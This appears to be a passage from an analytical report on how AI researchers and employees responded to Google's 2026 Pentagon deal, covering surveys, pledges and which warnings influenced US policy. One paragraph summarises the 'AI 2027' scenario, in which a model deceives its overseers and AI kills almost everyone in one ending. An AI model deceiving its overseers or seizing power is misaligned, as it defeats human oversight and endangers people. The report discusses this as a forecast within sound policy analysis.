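The withdrawal does not necessarily conflict with the April deal, because reviewers could not judge both in the same way. A contest for drone swarms has an obvious purpose, but under "any lawful use" terms the customer decides the purpose later, which Turner argues leaves reviewers with nothing definite to assess. The officials who rejected the drone contest might also reject a request to help Gemini choose targets, but the Pentagon would not have to send them one.

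### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

The protest against the Pentagon deal was much smaller than the one against Maven. About one in twenty Alphabet employees signed the Maven letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter to Pichai had about a thousand signatures by early May, which would be roughly one in 190 employees. Secrecy explains some of the difference, since many staff did not know Google was negotiating or that there was a letter to sign. It was also harder to tell them because mailing lists and the internal social network had been closed.

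Jobs had become less secure too. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, blamed cost-cutting across the industry and said companies now hope AI will replace some of their engineers. Engineers who expect layoffs have more reason to keep quiet, and resignations are less of a threat to a company that expects to need fewer engineers.

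This is less true of the best AI researchers. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that several of them, including one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to rival laboratories, and that the next major Gemini model was months behind schedule. As Turner had reasoned, such researchers could still hurt Google by leaving. But they can put pressure on it only if they are willing to use their position, and Turner could not get them to act together.

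A refusal by Google would also have achieved less than it did in 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Executives could tell staff that the Pentagon would have frontier models whatever Google did, and that the terms were now normal in the industry. A company that signed fourth or fifth could plausibly say that it had changed little, though the first to hold out might have changed the Pentagon's choices.

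The Next Web attributes some of the change to money, since the Maven contract was tiny and the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions of dollars. That market matters for the future, but the contracts are still small for Google. Like Anthropic's, Google's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon for prototype AI agents was worth up to $200 million, which Alphabet earns in revenue in about four hours.

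Fear of punishment probably mattered more. Google had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a similar label could have driven military contractors away from Google's cloud services. In a March memo to colleagues, Turner predicted that the company would give in, partly because of its government contracts and the monopoly cases against it. The Justice Department had already won two of these cases, and courts were still deciding what Google would have to change. Turner says senior managers assured him that Google would not sign. After what had happened to Anthropic, the administration may not have needed to threaten Google directly, and there is no public evidence that it did.

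### Whether to stay and influence decisions

Hassabis has made the best-known case for staying. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he wanted formal guarantees that would not depend on trusting anyone. He later told his biographer that he had decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders, so that he would have a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose. Someone in that position can see plans early, argue in private and perhaps stop a bad project before the public hears of it.

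Turner replies that this influence should have been visible in April, on an issue on which DeepMind's leaders had made promises, but that the deal contained no binding limits. He adds that when people pledge to defend a line and then stay after their employer crosses it, their next promise is less credible.

Turner makes a strong case that working from the inside failed in this instance. His case is weaker as a general rule, because successful private pressure leaves little trace. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and says that an unnamed senior person worked hard to stop the deal. The drone-swarm withdrawal also shows that internal review can matter. Dean's signature on the court brief attracted attention largely because he was still a Google executive. If he had resigned in February, the Pentagon would have found it easier to ignore.

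Leaving also has a downside for those who remain. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who resign, producing "a changing of the guard". If the staff who care most about limits leave first, a company may meet less resistance to its next contract. Liguori saw value in fighting from inside and did so for months, but found the strain too much. For her and Turner, staying also meant working for a company whose models they no longer wanted to improve.

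Some staff have tried to withhold part of their work rather than resign. Fortune (2026) reports that in May, 98 per cent of the union members who voted at DeepMind in Britain backed a bid for union recognition, and that their wider campaign included plans for research strikes, in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. More people may be willing to strike than to resign, because a strike can be over in a week and strikers keep their jobs. A strike would also put pressure on Google without the support of anyone as senior as Dean, if enough of the people who build Gemini took part.

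## How other AI researchers responded

The people who protested at Google and OpenAI in 2026 were a small minority of those who build AI. Thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, had publicly pledged to have nothing to do with autonomous weapons, and most researchers in the main survey on the subject opposed such work. But when the Pentagon pressed companies to drop their limits, few of the field's best-known figures took a public stand.

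### The 2018 pledge and the 2025 call

In July 2018, weeks after Google said it would leave Maven, the Future of Life Institute published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people signed at the launch, and the total later passed 5,000. They called for laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and promised that until such laws existed they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the signatories included DeepMind as an organisation, its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

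The pledge does not define "support". Turner argues that people who build Gemini are supporting autonomous weapons if Google supplies it to the Pentagon with no right to restrict its use. He thinks signatories at Google should explain how staying fits the pledge, say they no longer hold to it, or resign. Signatories could answer that failing to forbid a use is different from helping with it. Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

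His reading is reasonable for an executive who could have influenced the contract. But if it applied to everyone, researchers who publish models for anyone to download would also be breaking the pledge, since armies can use those models too, and few people can have meant that in 2018. On the narrowest reading, the pledge forbids only work on the weapons themselves, which most AI researchers were unlikely to do anyway.

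Researchers had more success in April 2018, when more than 50 of them, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with an arms manufacturer. KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott within days. Unlike the Pentagon, however, a university depends on foreign colleagues for joint papers and visits.

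The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI should never be allowed. Its examples included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Turner sees a contradiction in their signing the call and then staying silent five months later. His complaint is weaker here than for the pledge, because the call asked governments to act and didn't commit the signatories to do anything themselves.

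### The poll that never took place

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic at first seemed likely to provoke a wide response, but within months Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had all accepted the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February 2026, a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at the three companies had urged them to refuse the same demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described the makings of an "industrywide rebellion".

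Turner had hoped that eminent academics would help. On 25 February he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024. Stuart Russell, the campaigner against autonomous weapons, chairs its steering committee. Turner asked Russell for a statement from the association, and says Russell agreed to put the idea to a vote.

In Turner's account of the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association was "likely to be polling" its members on whether to take a position, and would try to do so online if there was time. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, said more firmly that the association would ask for members' opinions, and he directed anyone who had not joined to the membership desk. In a show of hands, almost everyone supported a statement. Turner paid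 $75 to join so that he could vote.

The association never held the poll or issued a statement. According to Turner, Nitzberg first said the association needed more time and was unsure which principle to cite. He also saw "pros and cons" in joining a fast-moving news story and wanted to improve the association's procedures for such cases. Later he said a statement was no longer necessary because Anthropic had made its own.

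The lack of time explains why the association missed the Pentagon's deadline two days later, but not why it did nothing in the two months before Google signed. The association may have feared that, as a young organisation, it would look partisan if it sided with one company against the US government. Turner accepts that people sometimes have to save their political influence for later. But he points out that he also asked for private introductions to decision-makers at Google, which would have carried much less risk, and that Nitzberg never replied.

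The statement might not have included much about weapons anyway. Russell proposed to defend a company's right to refuse a sale "without threat of economic destruction". When Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell replied that this seemed to be up to them.

Turner also approached Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had spoken out against military uses of AI years earlier. Bengio asked him to send an email, and his office then declined to make a statement and gave no reason. No public reply to Turner's essay from Russell, Bengio or the association is known, so Turner is the only source for what they said in private.

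### Hinton's criticism and Dean's departure

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has criticised Google more directly. He left the United States in the 1980s partly because the military funded so much AI research there, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes an interview from April 2025, two months after Google dropped its ban on weapons work. Hinton said he was "very disappointed", particularly because he knew that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, disliked military uses of AI. He guessed that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly, but said he had no inside information.

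In June 2026 Hinton said only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies. Turner asks why the field's leading figures had not applied more of that pressure that spring. Hinton attended the Paris conference only by video link. Turner had planned to reach him through Russell or Bengio, but does not say whether the request reached him.

Dean did more than any other senior figure at Google by signing the court brief supporting Anthropic. He left on 5 August 2026, more than three months after Google signed the Pentagon deal, to start an AI company with three colleagues. Dean said that Sundar Pichai had tried in several meetings to keep them, but they wanted the freedom of a start-up.

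Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, while acknowledging that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Dean did stop contributing to the models Google supplies to the military, but leaving to found a company would have had that result even without a pledge.

### The debate over Turner's essay

Most comments on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, praised Turner's persistence and his willingness to resign. These readers were likely to sympathise with him, so their comments are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought.

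Some of the disagreement was about blame. In *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) admired Turner's efforts but asked readers not to concentrate on Dean, who had gone further than almost anyone else. Mowshowitz blamed Hassabis more, for insisting that DeepMind's principles had not changed, but would have accepted an admission that Google had overruled Hassabis. One of the forum's moderators was uneasy that the essay was partly an attempt to get readers to punish DeepMind socially, though the forum still featured it.

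Turner has a fair answer to the complaint that he named people who owed him nothing. He agrees that nobody had to follow his advice, but says that people who make a public promise or build a reputation on opposing a weapon should expect questions about it. This applies well to Nitzberg and the signatories of the pledge, but less well to Bengio, who had made Turner no promise and had only told him to send an email.

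Other readers thought Turner was bound to fail. One who had worked at Google from 2013 to 2017 called the outcome "structurally very predictable", because the company's internal politics discouraged people from acting on their principles. But Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 under pressure from its staff. Most of the conditions that made that possible were gone by 2026, though this was harder to see in February than afterwards.

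Researchers were more willing to endorse a different kind of warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that senior scientists at rival laboratories backed his claim that AI could threaten humanity. Heads of AI companies had said similar things for years, so researchers could agree with Coxon without opposing their employer or asking it to turn away a customer.

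### What surveys show

The best evidence on what researchers believe is several years old. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 524 replies in September and October 2019, a response rate of 17 per cent. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed 160 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares their results with a 2021 survey of 1,178 software engineers by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon.

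All three found that answers depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 20% strongly opposed |
| Military logistics | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 6% strongly opposed |
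| Headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle | US AI professionals, 2020 | 42% willing to work on them |
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | US AI professionals, 2020 | 86% willing to work on it |
| Lethal force by AI without human supervision | US software engineers, 2021 | 71% uncomfortable with it |

Aiken and colleagues described one invented Pentagon project to each person, so the 42 and 86 per cent figures come from groups of only 19 and 21 people. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are unreliable. Overall, 38 per cent of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon AI projects, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. An "any lawful use" contract is hard to place in the table because it could cover every row.

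The response rates were also low, at 4 per cent for Aiken and colleagues' survey and about 1 per cent for RAND's. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, or people who distrust the Pentagon may have ignored the email. The surveys predate the first use of frontier models in war and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made military work more respectable in much of the technology industry.

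No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers with the same questions in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries on whether people who reject lethal autonomy on principle also support other military AI less. Among the researchers surveyed in 2019, strong opposition to autonomous weapons clearly did not extend to logistics.

Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems carefully over the next decade. Researchers ranked the risks of US–China competition last, at 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 2.5. Researchers may have thought the risk was real but that careful management would not help. Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to do Pentagon work. A greater threat from foreign adversaries would sway 40 per cent of those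 who already felt positive about such work, but only 9 per cent of those who felt negative. Warnings about China may therefore have more effect on engineers who are already willing to do this work.

### From opinions to action

In 2019, 31 per cent of machine-learning researchers surveyed said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. But only a handful of people are publicly known to have left Google in 2026 over its military work, although its AI laboratory alone employs thousands.

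The comparison is not quite fair, because Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model, and its staff could believe that nobody would use it in such a weapon. Some may also have privately threatened to resign. Still, people can say in a survey that they would resign without having to do it. Aiken and colleagues asked about milder projects and found that people who disliked one mostly said they would avoid working on it or tell a superior. Few said they would protest publicly or resign.

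The wider departures from Google DeepMind appear to have had other causes. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) spoke to three current employees and one former one, who blamed offers from richer rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting shares in other AI companies before they went public. One described working 60-hour weeks for long periods. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Shazeer, at least, was not moving to a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, since OpenAI had accepted them too.

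Mowshowitz expects the deal to make it harder for DeepMind to recruit and keep talent in the long run. He could be right, but the effect would be hard to detect because people rarely announce that they chose not to apply for a job. Some respondents in a study by Aiken and colleagues said that concerns about the Pentagon had already influenced where they worked.

There is also little evidence that the 2026 resignations changed what researchers study. The association behind the Paris conference already had a working group on autonomous weapons and escalation, and Bengio had just supervised a study of how military uses of AI relate to safety problems. Both began before the resignations. During the conference, a four-hour workshop covered how to make limits on AI verifiable and enforceable. When organisers asked about the biggest obstacle, the answer was a lack of political will.

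### What Chinese researchers have said

The surveys provide little evidence about researchers in China. So few of them responded to Zhang and colleagues' survey that the team left out their ratings of trust in the US and Chinese militaries. Respondents with a first degree from China rated the risks of US–China competition at 2.3, higher than the average researcher did, but many of them probably worked abroad.

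Some prominent Chinese researchers have spoken publicly about military AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people must keep effective and responsible control of all weapons that use AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor based in Beijing, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2021 that autonomous weapons were already a clear danger and that an arms race would speed up their use. In March 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing Award winner, joined Bengio, Russell and others in Beijing in a statement on red lines for AI. The statement opposed AI that would help people build weapons of mass destruction but did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

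These statements are compatible with Beijing's official support for human control, and none criticises a particular PLA programme. They may well be sincere, but they cannot show whether the people who made them would object to something the Chinese government wanted.

Saying more would be risky for Chinese researchers. The state funds much of China's AI research, and a 2021 law forbids anyone to slander or insult members of the armed forces. In 2023, regulators fined a comedy company about $2 million after one of its comedians alluded to a PLA slogan in a joke. Western researchers who hope for a joint refusal to build autonomous weapons would therefore be asking their Chinese colleagues to take a much greater risk than they would take themselves.

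## What the warnings changed in government policy

Employees can sometimes make a company change a contract, but changing government policy is harder. It is also harder to tell whether they have succeeded, because governments revise their military AI policies for many reasons at once, and a policy that follows a warning may have nothing to do with it.

### A test for influence

A warning probably changed policy if it meets four conditions:

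- Officials cited it, or records show that they discussed it before they decided.
- The change came after the warning, and soon enough for the warning to have mattered.
- The change matches what the person who gave the warning asked for.
- No other cause explains the change better.

Citing a warning does not always show that it changed policy, since an official who has already decided to buy more AI may quote an expert who agrees. Officials who give way to protesters have reason not to admit it, so a missing citation is weaker evidence that a warning had no effect if the warning urged restraint. A close match between what a warning requested and the resulting policy is better evidence of influence, especially if few others asked for the same thing.

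### The Pentagon's reaction to protests at Google

The 2018 protest at Google did not stop Project Maven, but it may have contributed to the Pentagon's ethical principles for military AI. That year the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, to draft them. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, including one that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, described Google's departure from the project as a canary in a coal mine. He was glad it had happened before a crisis in which the armed forces needed the company's help.

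An official cited the protest by Google's staff, and the timing is consistent with the protest having influenced the Pentagon's principles. But the principles poorly match the staff's request that Google stay out of war. They ban no weapons, and the Pentagon hoped they would reassure technology companies it wanted to work with.

The reaction in 2026 was less public. On 18 March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks attributed this to the company's exit from Maven. A former official said the court brief signed by Google staff on 9 March had added to the concern, and that some people in the administration feared Google would agree to a deal and later back out. All of them spoke anonymously. Nothing in the report suggests that the brief changed anyone's mind about weapons or surveillance.

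The Pentagon showed little reluctance that spring. On 10 March, the day after the brief, its technology chief, Emil Michael, announced that the department would provide Google's AI agents to its three million staff. He also said he was discussing their use on classified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Google and the Pentagon signed the classified deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). If the brief delayed that deal, it did so by seven weeks at most. By August, a Pentagon official had boasted that the department put a new version of Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release, according to the *New York Times*'s *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

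### Did protest make officials prefer compliant suppliers?

A buyer who fears that a supplier will back out can choose companies less likely to object, or buy from several so that no single refusal matters. Either course would reduce protesters' influence.

If each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing during a crisis, a department with one supplier has the same chance of losing its AI. With three suppliers that decide independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But if staff at all three companies act together, the chance could stay close to 20 per cent. Joint appeals, such as the 2026 letter from employees of OpenAI and Google, therefore threaten the strategy of using several suppliers more than a protest at one company does.

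NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, told agencies to use several vendors and ordered them to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. Waivers can last no more than a year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

The timing suggests that staff protests in 2026 did not cause this policy. The Pentagon divided its main cloud contract among four companies in 2022 and signed agreements for AI agents with four companies in July 2025. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause in January 2026, more than a month before the staff letters. The Maven protest came before all of these decisions and may have influenced them, but other causes explain them better. The Pentagon divided the cloud contract after Amazon sued over an earlier one awarded to Microsoft alone. The rule on companies' conduct looks like a response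 to Anthropic.

Protest may still have backfired somewhat, because officials who already wanted suppliers that would not object could cite Google's history as a reason. But a company that never objects is also less likely to tell the Pentagon that its model is unreliable, so this preference is risky for officials too.

### Rules in the annual defence bill

Legislators have come closer than the Pentagon to what the protesters wanted. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress as far from passing any limits, though Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said congressional offices had been in touch more often in recent weeks. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" that would give the human operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think.

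By mid-June several Democrats had introduced bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had put much of one of them into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. That bill came from Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which also borrowed from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

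The Senate draft would write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its reviews and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting its own policy. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of how it selects targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses, which could have included the false report about the Chinese ship.

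The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and other military AI. It assigned their testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own draft on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk, a technology news outlet. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. The draft would also extend the directive to mission planning, which could bring the Maven Smart System under it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called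 the extension a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft also includes a framework for putting new AI models into service quickly.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its defense policy bill on 22 July. Senate Democrats blocked the bill that month over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text negotiated from the committee's draft and the House bill. Both chambers still have to pass this text and the president has to sign it, and its wording may differ from the June drafts.

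The protesters gained less on surveillance. The Senate draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. But employees had worried mainly about legal surveillance. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

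The bills pass the test on timing and partly on content, but they have several other plausible causes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made Directive 3000.09 a political issue, and American forces were using AI to choose targets in Iran. Congress had also been tightening its oversight for years and had added a reporting requirement on autonomous weapons to each of the last three defence acts, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. Members of both parties had proposed the rule on nuclear launches in 2023. The letters from AI staff may have strengthened the case for legislation, but Congress would probably have considered such rules without them.

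### Chaillan's warning that America was losing

Nicolas Chaillan, who wanted the Pentagon to move faster, resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer in September 2021, complaining that the department put people without technical experience in charge of software projects. A month later he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". He blamed bureaucracy, long debates about the ethics of AI and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, so his warning was partly a reply to the Maven protest.

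An Air Force spokesperson told the newspaper that Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, had discussed Chaillan's recommendations with him. That December the Pentagon announced a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brought several scattered teams together. The office fits what Chaillan wanted, and the timing is consistent with his influence, but it would probably have existed without him. In March 2021 a commission created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt and Robert Work had already warned that the country was unprepared for competition in AI, and had set out detailed reforms. That June the Pentagon had also started its own programme to speed up the use of AI and data.

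Hegseth's speed-first strategy of January 2026 is closer to what Chaillan asked for, but it came more than four years later, under a different president and after frontier models had arrived. Hegseth is not known to have credited him. By then Chaillan had founded Ask Sage, which sells AI software to government agencies, so he had a financial interest in faster adoption.

### Aschenbrenner's call for a government project

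Leopold Aschenbrenner did safety research at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of about 165 pages. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Many copies of such a system, he argued, could then speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could slow down for safety at the most dangerous point. He also urged AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and expected the government to take charge through something like the Manhattan Project.

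The essays reached people with political connections. Ivanka Trump recommended them online in September 2024, though she held no office. In November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for human-level AI. The proposal came soon after the essays and closely resembled them, and the idea was unusual enough for the resemblance to be some evidence of influence. But there is no public evidence that the commissioners took it from Aschenbrenner, and comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb were already common.

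Two other policies resemble his requests. In October 2024 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies, but he had commissioned that order a year earlier, before the essays existed. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for AI that matches human abilities and to study rivals' efforts to build it. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee had been set up.

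Washington has not adopted Aschenbrenner's main ideas. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The programme applies AI to scientific research but leaves frontier models in private hands. A month later he allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to China, which could reduce the US lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

### Kokotajlo's warning about the race itself

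Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. In April 2025, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which Chinese spies steal an American company's best model. American officials see how small their lead is and refuse to slow down, even after researchers find signs that the next model is deceiving them. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone, while in the other the company pauses to build a safer system and humanity survives.

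Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would keep going if America stopped. The officials in the scenario reason in much the same way.

This is the clearest case of a senior official reading an insider's warning, but it is hard to connect to any policy. Two months later the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, which Kokotajlo would support, but so would many of the companies and academics the White House had consulted. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered their scenario as a forecast, without a list of proposals, so officials had no specific request to meet.

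### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. The letter did not concern weapons. By mid-August, more than 1,300 people had signed it.

According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, people in the administration and elsewhere responded to the warnings by asking, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they estimated at about six months. This is a fair objection to one country slowing down alone, but the employees had asked for an international effort. Officials could still doubt that China would agree to one or honor it.

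In early August the administration told leading AI companies that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already alarmed officials, explain this decision better than the employees' letter, which came shortly before it but asked for something different. The US and China also agreed to hold talks on AI in September, but their leaders had settled on a dialogue in May, before the letter.

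### Which warnings fit what officials wanted

The table compares six warnings, starting with those that urged restraint or described the dangers of a race.

| Warning | Request | Official response | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint: Google staff on Maven, 2018 | Google should leave the business of war | Maven continued with other suppliers; the Pentagon adopted ethical principles | The Pentagon needed technology companies' help |
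| Restraint: letters and court brief, 2026 | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons; no penalties for Anthropic | Some officials became wary of Google, but the Pentagon signed with it; Congress drafted rules | Anthropic's refusal; the war with Iran; earlier oversight laws |
| Restraint: Kokotajlo, 2025 | No specific policy; avoid a reckless race | Vance read it but doubted that China would pause | Many others wanted the safety research in the White House plan |
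| Restraint: "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | International tools to pace automated AI research | "What about China?"; reviews of new models | The hacking abilities of Mythos |
| Speed: Chaillan, 2021 | Faster adoption and less debate about ethics | A new AI office in 2021; a strategy that put speed first in 2026 | The 2021 commission; frontier models; a new administration |
| Speed: Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A safe lead over China, better security and a government project | A commission proposed such a project, but the government has not started one | Wider alarm about China |

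None of the six warnings clearly passes the whole test. By a looser standard, policy has moved further towards what Chaillan and Aschenbrenner wanted than towards what the others did. Suppose a generous observer counts those two as successes and the other four as failures. If success had nothing to do with the type of warning, the chance that the two successes would be the two that urged speed is 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the six are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and the scoring is open to argument.

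The atomic bomb offers a sharper comparison, because one physicist, Leo Szilard, gave both kinds of warning. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee within weeks, but it spent little, and the project grew quickly only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues on the project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Officials did not pass the petition to President Truman before the bombing.

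Warnings that urge speed may have another advantage, because an agency that follows them can usually expect more money and authority, whereas restraint means giving something up. Officials may be more open to restraint when they lose little by it. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons fits this pattern, because the armed forces had little use for them. The Senate's ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons also fits, since no American commander is known to want such a system. Officials are harder to persuade when they fear that a rival will gain from their restraint, as Vance's answer to Douthat shows.

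China has no comparable public record. Researchers can see some of what the PLA wants to buy, but not who persuaded it to buy or reject something. The *New York Times* reported in August that some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official now at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that they see a gap in capability that may favour the United States. Warnings from Chinese scientists may have encouraged this interest, or fear of falling behind may explain all of it.
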